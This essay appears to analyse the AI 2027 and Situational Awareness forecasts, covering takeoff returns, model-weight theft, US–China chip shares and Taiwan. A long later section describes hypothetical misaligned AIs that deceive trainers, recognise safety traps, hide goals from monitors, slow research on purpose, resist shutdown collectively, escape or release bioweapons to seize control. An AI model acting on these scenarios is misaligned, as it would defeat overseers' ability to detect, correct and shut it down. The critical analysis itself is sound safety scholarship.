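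Kokotajlo and Lifland get 21 from the speed and number of workers alone (7 times 3), so in effect they assume an elasticity near 1. Their survey question covered only a tenfold cut in computation, so it can't confirm this. They assumed that a further cut would hurt in the same proportion, but if the elasticity is below 1, each further cut hurts more than the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set two conditions for an explosion. Labour must be able to replace computation well enough, and AIs must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. They tried to estimate how well labour can replace computation from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but the results were inconclusive. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on this, and an experiment that gave research teams random amounts of labour and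 chips would be expensive.

For their second condition, forecasters use a number called r. It is how many times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The break-even value is 1. Above it, each round of progress more than pays for the next and progress accelerates, and below it progress slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median assumptions imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, had a best guess of 2 and later lowered it to 1.2. Putting different values into the supplement's own formula, with its multipliers unchanged, shows how much depends on this number:

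| r | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 3.5 months |
| 2.3 | 60 | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 520 | 8 years |

Davidson disagrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland partly over what to measure. Davidson mostly estimates how much less computation new algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to count how much computation the old algorithms would need to match a new result, which may be enormous or infinite. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think doubling is too little. They may be right, but such gains are hard to measure, so there is little evidence for a high r.

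Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked in recent data for the break-even point, where AI progress starts to feed itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, and they assume that each tripling has required AI companies to triple their research effort. To break even, seven more points must therefore triple research effort without more people or chips, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

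The observed figure is about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation uses the fourfold speed-up that the company's staff reported in a survey, and that figure is very likely an overestimate. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

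The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold for everything that goes into a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

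Their paper also describes how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose a model's computing cost has two equal parts and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that part to zero, the total only halves. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms rather than researchers. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. Several researchers say they see this pattern in practice. AIs might also become superhuman at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving as fast at other work. The scenario could then reach something like its SIAR but take much longer than the supplement's two months to get from there to superintelligence.

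*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of returns, r, combines. Better capability lets AIs do a larger share of research tasks, and better efficiency gets more research out of each chip on the tasks they can already do. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do, and capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

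Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The capability estimate is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4, so they may be right that new abilities matter a lot. In Tadepalli's model, though, new abilities can't make up for slow gains in efficiency. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten, and he finds that knowing their true size would do more to resolve whether an explosion occurs than knowing everything else in the model.

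An explosion by his definition could still be slow. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the growth rate by only about 5%, whereas a return of 4 raises it eightfold. His 49% also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training stops the process, which biases it towards an explosion.

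## Espionage, computing power and US–China rivalry in the two scenarios

If AI research speeds up as much as Situational Awareness and AI 2027 predict, a country a few months behind the leader could face AI far better than its own. Both forecasts therefore have the United States and China racing, and in both, American companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their work. The forecasts differ on which American advantage will last.

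In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that China could outbuild the United States. He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest clusters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. By his estimate, Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse in performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He therefore thought the American edge lay in algorithms.

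In *AI 2027*, the United States keeps its advantage in chips, but Chinese spies get its algorithms. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are about six months behind the best American ones. In February 2027, it closes most of the gap in models by stealing the weights of Agent-2.

### RAND's security levels and the theft of Agent-2

Both forecasts draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a company's defences can withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates when the fictional company OpenBrain reaches each level.

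| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | OpenBrain's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000, several days | already passed |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | up to $10,000, several weeks | until early 2026 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million, about 10 experts | from mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by intelligence agencies | up to $10 million, about 100 people | August 2027 |
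| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people | December 2027 |

In Dean's more precise version of the scale, defences reach a level if they have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from copying the weights within two months. The time limit matters because the file is large. He expects the best model to take up 10 terabytes by April 2027, so a thief would have to move five terabytes a month. That is about 15 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. The main step towards SL3 is therefore to restrict the fast connections that leave the data centres.

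When China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's defences are built to stop ten experts with $1 million, while the attackers have the resources in the table's last row. By these definitions, the theft is almost certain to succeed. A reader could dispute whether Beijing would make it a top priority and whether companies would still be at SL3 by then. After the theft, OpenBrain closes more connections, so another such attempt would take over three months, but one remaining spy passes on algorithmic secrets until August.

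Dean supports this mostly with expert opinion. At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people do, but they also know more about it.

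The quick recovery has less support. Ten respondents in a second poll gave a 41.5% chance that a cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean still had OpenBrain reach SL5 by the end of 2027, because AI and government involvement advance faster in the scenario. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres, was still in its first revision.

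In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites past state espionage as evidence. Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives, and other attackers took 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. The second theft weakens his argument that only a government could protect AGI. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but says no one else has the expertise or the legal powers. His closest example from AI is a Chinese national arrested for stealing AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. That case shows an insider could take code, which is much easier than copying a leading model's weights.

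Companies can copy some advances without stealing them. Aschenbrenner notes that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta had published. Dean expected DeepSeek's open models to make security a lower priority for companies through 2025, because those models had brought freely available AI closer to the frontier.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack them and notes that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures, one kilobyte a month for secrets and two terabytes for weights, imply two billion times less. He also assumes that 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to the main secrets are passing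 them to China by the end of 2026.

Aschenbrenner said such secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. RAND estimates that algorithmic progress usually brings roughly a threefold gain a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes a little over two years to build and a hundredfold advantage a little over four, while the six-month lead Dean assumes is worth less than a factor of two. Aschenbrenner also expected a new training method to get around the shortage of data, which might be worth far more than steady efficiency gains. But if secrets leak as easily as he says, a lead based on them is unlikely to last.

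### How much the chips decide

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. DeepCent, the Chinese project, uses about three-quarters of China's share, or 7.5% of the world total, so OpenBrain has 2.7 times as much computing power. OpenBrain's AIs speed up algorithmic research 25-fold, compared with 10-fold for DeepCent's, a ratio of 2.5. AI 2027 describes this as China moving at half OpenBrain's pace and attributes the gap mainly to a shortage of chips.

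The result depends on a figure that differs between the story and its supplement. In the compute forecast, Dean projects that China will hold about 13% of the world's computing power through 2027 and devote 90% of that to AGI. DeepCent would then have nearly 12% of the world total, and OpenBrain's advantage would shrink from 2.7 times to 1.7 times.

Measurements so far fit AI 2027's shares of computing power well. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of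 about two million. AI 2027 has China going from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026, which implies about 2.1 million at the end of 2025.

The agreement is closer than the data justify, because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate also covers only chips that physically enter China, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes that American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

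The post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that Dean's section on chip production almost completely ignores China. It cites a Huawei paper on CloudMatrix 384, which links many of the company's chips with very fast connections. The post argues that such systems could rival Nvidia's within one to three years if cost is no object and everything works. The criticism is right about that section, which is mainly about the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its suppliers. In the story, however, Huawei makes two million of its 910C chips in the year to mid-2026, equivalent to 800,000 H100s.

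The number of chips Huawei can make matters more than how well it connects them. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, which argues for restricting sales of Nvidia's B30A chip to China, attributes the shortfall to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment and thinks China can't meet even its own demand. Aschenbrenner judged 7-nanometre technology good enough but left open how many chips China could make with it. On this point, events have favoured AI 2027 over his essay.

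American policy could still narrow the gap. In AI 2027, the White House tightens export controls in August 2027. In reality, it had made Nvidia's H200 chip available to Chinese buyers by early 2026. Janet Egan, who co-wrote a report on the new rule for the Center for a New American Security, told TIME that it would "significantly boost China's AI capabilities", because a shortage of advanced chips had been the main constraint on them.

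The story's other assumption about chips is that one American company pulls ahead of the rest. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That was about 11% of a world total of some 15 million, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and slightly more than the 9% Dean had given the leading company. But Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind probably had about as many. Dean's projection for the end of 2027 gives OpenAI 20%, Google 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%, and those gaps are too small to explain a lead of three to nine months. Kokotajlo replied to a similar objection on the AI Futures Project's blog that returns to scale would make competition more winner-take-all once the intelligence explosion begins. If so, the current closeness is weak evidence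 about 2027, but the single leader remains a prediction.

### Taiwan

Taiwan matters in AI 2027 because TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026. After the theft of Agent-2, both countries move forces towards the island, and in August 2027 Chinese hawks again call for action as China's project falls further behind. The Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres.

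On the story's schedule, a blockade would come too late to help China much. The world has about 80 million H100-equivalents by August 2027, and Dean projects 100 million by the end of the year. Stopping every shipment in August would deprive the United States of only its share of the last 20 million before OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December. A blockade makes more sense if takeoff lasts several years, which many critics of the scenario think more likely.

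China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure describes trade between industries, not the AI race, so a government might accept the damage if it were convinced that superintelligence was months away, but otherwise it would have a strong reason to wait.

### Whether Beijing is racing

In AI 2027, China's leader prefers manufacturing to software and resists a big push for AGI until mid-2026. He then starts a national effort, which sends over 80% of new chips to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By February 2027 the site has two million H100-equivalents and draws two gigawatts.

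The public evidence from late 2026 looks different. In October, Epoch AI still described six leading Chinese AI firms, which made money from apps, model access, corporate and government customers, licensing, advertising and cloud services. Together they earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

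Chinese customs officials also initially blocked imports of the H200 chips that Washington had just allowed. The block makes more sense if Beijing cares more about its own chipmakers than about reaching AGI first, since a government racing to AGI would presumably take every chip it could get. IFP expected Beijing to restrict American chips in some sectors to create demand for Huawei's. But TIME reported the view that China has an incentive to look as if it might refuse the chips.

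These facts support critics who think China's strategy is to spread AI through its economy rather than to race for AGI. They don't settle the question, because in the story the companies at first share only ideas, which would be hard to see from abroad. A two-gigawatt site would be much harder to hide, so 2027 will be a better test than 2026. Aschenbrenner allowed that Beijing might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation, but he wouldn't count on it. He expected Chinese leaders to take notice when AI began to automate software engineering and companies reached valuations of $10 trillion.

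Another objection is that forecasts like these help to create the race they describe. Aschenbrenner called it a "saving grace" that Chinese leaders probably didn't yet believe in AGI, but he was publishing an essay telling Washington that superintelligence could let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A Chinese official who read it would have good reason to start racing. His argument that Beijing would notice anyway answers only part of the objection, because China's response also depends on what it thinks the United States intends. In AI 2027, each government's fear of losing drives the other's, and American officials turn down Chinese approaches about arms control.

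### What a lead of a few months is worth

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, building a lead of 20 to 30 years would take two or three years. OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent in AI 2027 would equal less than two years of ordinary progress, and armies also need time to build what their researchers invent.

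He makes a different argument for a lead of months, which he says could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI. The better AI might then disable an enemy's forces by hacking. In Dean's estimates for December 2027, OpenBrain's AI can handle hacking tasks 50 times longer than DeepCent's can, yet American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by only 40%. DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks, and armed forces could do the same with their own sites.

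*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes military superiority from a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority". Superiority is more plausible, but it is a weaker reason to race, because a country that is behind can still retaliate if it has working nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could prevent retaliation too, by finding submarines and intercepting missiles, but he thinks complete dominance would require a lead of a couple of years.

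Aschenbrenner's case for a lead is stronger when it concerns safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its AIs and still be ahead. With a two-month lead, he writes, there is "no margin at all for safety". In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a two-month lead when its safety team asks to stop using Agent-4.

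## What the endings assume about misaligned AI

OpenBrain's safety team is right to want Agent-4 stopped only if Agent-4 is working against the company. In AI 2027 it is, and the explanation rests on four premises:

1. Training rewards the model for succeeding at difficult tasks far more than for being honest.
2. Trainers can check honesty only in narrow areas, such as well-defined machine-learning tasks, where they can easily tell an honest answer from a dishonest one.
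3. The model's reasoning becomes unreadable, first to people and then to the weaker AIs that people use to check it.
4. The model designs its own successor.

Agent-4 develops the wrong goals because its training is lopsided and the checks on its honesty are weak. These goals stay hidden because people can't read its reasoning. Agent-4 also designs Agent-5, which lets it pass on goals of its own choosing. *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), assumes that OpenBrain spends about 95% of its research effort and experiment computing on making the model more capable. Checking is also slow, because people need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in a day.

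### How a helpful assistant goes wrong

*AI 2027* describes step by step how the AI becomes misaligned, and calls the description "best-guess speculation". In this account, learning to predict text lets a model imitate any kind of author, which is harmless. OpenBrain then successfully trains it to be one particular character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. But later training to complete long tasks on its own gradually weakens that character.

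The meaning of "honest" may shift so that convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. The model may also learn that it can lie when a task requires it. The most important change is in its motives. At first the model gathers information, resources and approval because they help it serve its users. Reasoning back to that purpose each time takes computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit of gathering them. The model ends up pursuing knowledge and influence for their own sake.

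This makes Agent-3 something like an employee who avoids trouble and tells the boss what he wants to hear. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of the same training, until nothing recognisable remains of the original character. Individual copies don't resist being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company does.

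OpenBrain sets traps for Agent-4, but they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises the traps and behaves well. The researchers also build deliberately misaligned models to test their methods. These experiments show that the methods would miss a scheming model, but they can't show that Agent-4 is scheming, so the company's leaders can still treat the warnings as false alarms.

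### The goals the authors considered

AI 2027 had to give its AIs one specific set of goals, but the authors thought several were possible. Kokotajlo lists them, with estimates by him, Larsen and Lifland of how likely each is to feature prominently in an AI like Agent-3. The figures add up to more than 100% because one AI can have several kinds of goal.

| Goals of an AI like Agent-3 | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
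|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wrote in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the Spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A mixture in which the situation decides which goal applies | 80% | 90% | 80% |
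| A mixture that balances several goals at once | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The argument that training will produce a model that cares only about reward is that any other goal will sometimes lead to a lower score, and training will then push the model towards the score. But people also learn through rewards, and few besides drug addicts are obsessed with the reward itself. A careful safety team could also expose a reward-seeking model by offering it a large reward for something the Spec plainly forbids.

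The story instead has Agent-4 pursue things that correlated with reward in training. Kokotajlo's example is an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same score in training. The experiment shows that a model can learn the wrong goal while passing every test, but it doesn't show which wrong goal a large model would learn. Kokotajlo calls predicting this more an art than a science, "if even that".

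His argument for a distorted Spec is more convincing. Suppose the Spec requires Agent-3 always to act in humanity's best interests, and during a coding task Agent-3 stops to consider whether humanity would be better off if superintelligence arrived more slowly. The pause slows the work, and anyone who saw it in the logs would probably take it for a bug. Training therefore favours a model that believes whatever lets it keep working. This requires no hostile intent, and people and institutions often do the same.

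It also leads to a milder failure than the race ending requires. All three authors gave at least 80% to a mixture of goals in which the situation determines which one applies. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a humanitarian mission, which follows the mission when its demands are unmistakable and otherwise maximises profit. An AI like that would flatter its users and cut corners, but it might still refuse to help kill everyone, since any Spec would clearly forbid that. The estimates are for Agent-3, and in the story heavier training has removed this restraint from Agent-4 by September 2027. The race ending depends on that change, which is much harder to support than the dishonesty that precedes it.

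An AI could also be dishonest without any long-term goal. In a comment under *What goals will AIs have?*, the forum version of his list, Kokotajlo wondered whether he should have written about traits, principles or virtues rather than goals. A model that merely lacks the principle of honesty would do a lot of damage, but it would have no reason to build a successor that takes over the world.

Unlike the dates, this part of the story isn't supported by a numerical model. Lifland told Filan that the AIs turn out misaligned largely because that was the team's median view at the start, and views are hard to change. He said he was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. He has thought about simulating an AI's goals step by step, along with what tests reveal about them, but nobody knows how to build the central part, which would predict what goals a given kind of training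 produces.

### What 2026 adds

During 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. This fits the premise that training for success outweighs training in rules, and an agent that oversteps to finish a task behaves much like Agent-3. It doesn't establish that any model has Agent-4's long-term goals. A model might overstep because it seeks reward, has a distorted Spec or has come to value influence, so these incidents don't show which row of the table is right. Better evidence for the story would be an agent that hid the same aim across many separate tasks, or that deliberately did bad work on research that might expose it.

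OpenAI also reported that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor. The AI 2027 team had written that its story would be much more optimistic if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, so this counts against the optimistic version. But reasoning can be harder to monitor without being as opaque as Agent-4's, which even Agent-3 can't read. Monitors that miss some bad reasoning can still catch a plot that goes on for months.

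### Whether Agent-4 could carry out its plan

Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to itself on the first attempt, although people have failed to align any of the models before it. Filan asked why alignment should be so much easier for an AI. Lifland agreed that if alignment is hard for people, it is probably somewhat hard for AIs too, and said this is why Agent-4 deliberately slows some of its other research to gain time. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts much more thought into the problem than human researchers would, and he guessed at least 1,000 times as much.

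He also suggested that copying goals a model already has may be easier than installing new ones, but he accepted that some versions of this argument don't fit the story. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a goal different from its own, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 would not arrive at that goal by default. The plan therefore depends on Agent-4 solving a problem its makers failed to solve, how to give a model a chosen goal. The best reason to think it could is the amount of work it can do.

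Agent-4 also chooses to stay inside the company, whereas many earlier stories of AI takeover begin with an escape. Lifland reasons that an escaped AI would have few chips, because the leading companies control most of them, and the AIs inside those companies would soon overtake it. People might also notice and unite against it. An AI that stays gets the company's computing power, then a say in the company's decisions, and eventually the trust of the government.

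Max Harms disagrees in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presents as his own view. He points out that Agent-4 will have read the scenario and will know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to take control of the machines it runs on and set up plans that take effect if anyone stops it. He thinks that if a scandal led to a shutdown, it would campaign to be recognised as a person, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it. The slowdown ending supports him, because Agent-4 stays put and OpenBrain shuts it down. The team concedes in a footnote that an AI might prefer to escape if aligning its successor looked difficult, or if it expected to survive being caught because its makers were too rushed to fix the problem properly.

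In other writers' scenarios, the AI escapes. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, as Lifland remembers it, an AI releases a biological weapon for which it already has vaccines, and gives the vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. This AI doesn't need a robot economy first, because the surviving people can do the physical work. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Steven Veld wrote as a trainee working with the AI Futures Project, a misaligned AI lets China steal it and makes the theft look like ordinary espionage. This gives the AI a state with chips to run it on.

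Better security at the data centres might prevent what happens in Clymer's and Veld's stories, but it would do little against the race ending of AI 2027, where OpenBrain and the government willingly give Agent-5 its power. The AI 2027 team says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials would use it because it gave better advice than their staff and because their rivals were using it.

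### Whether there would be only one

In both endings, the United States and China agree to switch to chips that run a single type of AI. Filan suggested that if three companies were equally advanced, each company's AI would influence perhaps a third of the government. Lifland accepted that having several companies would make it harder for one group to seize power and would narrow the gap between what an AI can do in secret and what the public sees. He added that the companies might race harder because they distrust one another.

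He still expected one of them to pull ahead. A government may come to favour one supplier and follow its advice, and a company with better AIs gets more out of each chip, so it could buy chips from its rivals. If all the companies' AIs were misaligned, they might also cooperate against people, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending. Lifland was unsure of this because it depends on how similar the AIs' goals are.

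Filan also described an argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, for expecting many AIs to leave people alone. AIs that want different things will need to trade, and trade requires property rights. An AI that robs humans because they are obsolete sets a precedent for better AIs to rob it later. Lifland replied that there are limits to intelligence, so an AI might reach a point where it no longer fears its successors. He also thought that a fast takeoff would probably include a moment when one or a few actors could settle the future for everyone. If takeoff is slow, which he also finds plausible, Assadi's argument is much stronger.

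### Whether it would win, and whether it would kill

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts a reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin objects that AI 2027 gives one AI overwhelming powers of attack while the rest of the world gets no better at defending itself. The objection is strong against the final scene, in which a dozen engineered diseases kill almost everyone in 2030, even though the world had cures for most diseases by 2029.

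AI 2027 implies that nobody independent remains to mount a defence, because Consensus-1 runs the factories and has captured the governments. The question is then whether other companies and countries could prepare one in 2027 and 2028, when they still have their own AIs and could use them to find software flaws or detect new diseases. In the story, they have little time to do this, and the best models are kept secret from them.

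Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that how much a lead matters depends on how AIs grow. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. For example, if two AIs double in power every two months and one is two months behind, the leader is always twice as powerful. If the doublings keep getting shorter, the lead grows. Once a doubling takes half a month, a two-month lead amounts to about four doublings, or a factor of 16. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as an improvement that multiplies one AI's computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first can use it to find the next ones before anyone else. Buterin's objection to the story is therefore partly an objection to its fast takeoff, and a reader who expects AI to go from automated coding to superintelligence in months has less reason to accept that objection.

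The authors are less sure that a misaligned AI would kill everyone than the story suggests. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial growth only slightly, so it might do so if it cared about them even a tiny amount, or if it expected something in return from aliens who care about humans. Harms doesn't think a superintelligence would need a biological weapon. He expects it to breed people into something like pets, tell them to kill themselves, or use ordinary robots where necessary.

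Neither man disputes that people lose control. Asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years to act, Lifland said that it would lose a negligible share of the resources in space by waiting, and would gain time to build an economy that runs without human workers. He thinks the outcome is settled long before it acts.

### Whether the slowdown could work

Harms, by contrast, criticizes the slowdown ending, which he says contains "wildly optimistic miracles", and calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. He doubts that an American president or China's leader would take misalignment seriously, since people used to managing other people will ask for better oversight of Agent-4 when they need a fundamentally different kind of AI. If one country stopped and went back to older models, he expects the other to overtake it. If both stopped, he expects enthusiasts to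 take the models to a third country and both governments to cheat anyway.

These are guesses about politicians, one of whom Harms calls "wildly unpredictable". His technical objection is better. In the slowdown ending, the researchers choose between training methods by reading the reasoning of the resulting models. Harms warns that selecting hard for models that seem safe also selects for models that hide what they are thinking. Suppose researchers try 100 methods. Two produce an aligned model, two produce a model whose reasoning only looks aligned, and 96 produce visibly bad ones. Reading the reasoning rejects all 96, but half of the models that pass are deceptive. The ending is plausible only if deceptive models are much rarer than aligned ones, or if the researchers have another way to tell them apart.

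The slowdown ending also begins with OpenBrain being lucky enough to notice what Agent-4 is doing. The team writes in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would notice. Lifland told Filan that in this ending "we barely got by", and did not defend it as a plan. Harms thinks that probably only a global moratorium would work, and the AI Futures Project's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 is closer to his position than to either ending.

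## June 2025 onward: objections to the curve fitting

The AI 2027 team published the code behind its dates, so others can examine them. The most thorough criticism of that code is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published on 19 June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It deals mainly with the model that extends METR's time-horizon trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered in a comment, and AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, around December 2025.

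### A curve with a fixed end date

In the model's superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, and the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. The critique's main point is that neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs affects that date. On this curve, even an AI that started at one nanosecond and needed to reach a trillion years would get there before 2030. For dates after the 45 months, the formula gives complex numbers.

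A Reddit user had tried something similar, changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This moved the starting point back about 36 doublings, yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs with constant doubling times. Without any speedup from AI, 36 doublings take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but 44 months in the superexponential runs.

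The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, not as time passes. On that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that doublings should not start getting easier until AIs can do tasks that take at least several minutes. He did not object to the model giving meaningless results after a singularity.

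The reply makes the idea defensible, but the end date still depends on only two numbers, the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each later one is than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in seven and a half years with 5% shrinkage, in under four years with 10%, and in two and a half years with 15%. The model used a fixed 10% until Lifland's revision of May 2025 added uncertainty to it.

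### Why the curve might bend

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project thought it should have given superexponential growth more weight than Lifland's original 45%. One of its arguments comes from Kwa and colleagues, who reasoned that an AGI that can do every task a human expert can has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually become vertical.

An infinite horizon made little sense to titotal, since it would mean a task that takes a person forever. Lifland answered that the measure is relative to people, so an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on whatever people can do, however long it takes them. He imagined a human coder sped up 100 times. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of completing some task, the fast one can make 100 attempts in the same time and has an 87% chance of completing it, provided they can recognise success.

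This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but it gives little evidence of when, and a forecast of 2027 depends on the bend coming early. Lifland concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he doubts it.

His other argument is that longer tasks demand progressively fewer new skills. The critique questions this, especially for language models. An amateur can finish a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience, and the training data contain far fewer examples of long jobs than of short ones. Zvi disagrees because he thinks anyone who can keep a project going for a year has solved most of the problem of keeping it going for ten, and that people struggle with the longer project mainly because they age and their lives change.

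Lifland then estimated how hard it is to extend the horizon at different lengths, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. His answers implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the 10% rule was too aggressive for the short horizons AIs had in 2025. At 7%, the curve takes 64 months to reach infinity instead of 45. The estimates come from one programmer's sense of how projects feel, and he doesn't claim they are strong evidence.

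He gave up a third argument, that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. As titotal pointed out, this counts against his case. If older models came out seven months after they were finished and newer ones come out after one, a trend based on release dates makes progress look faster than it was.

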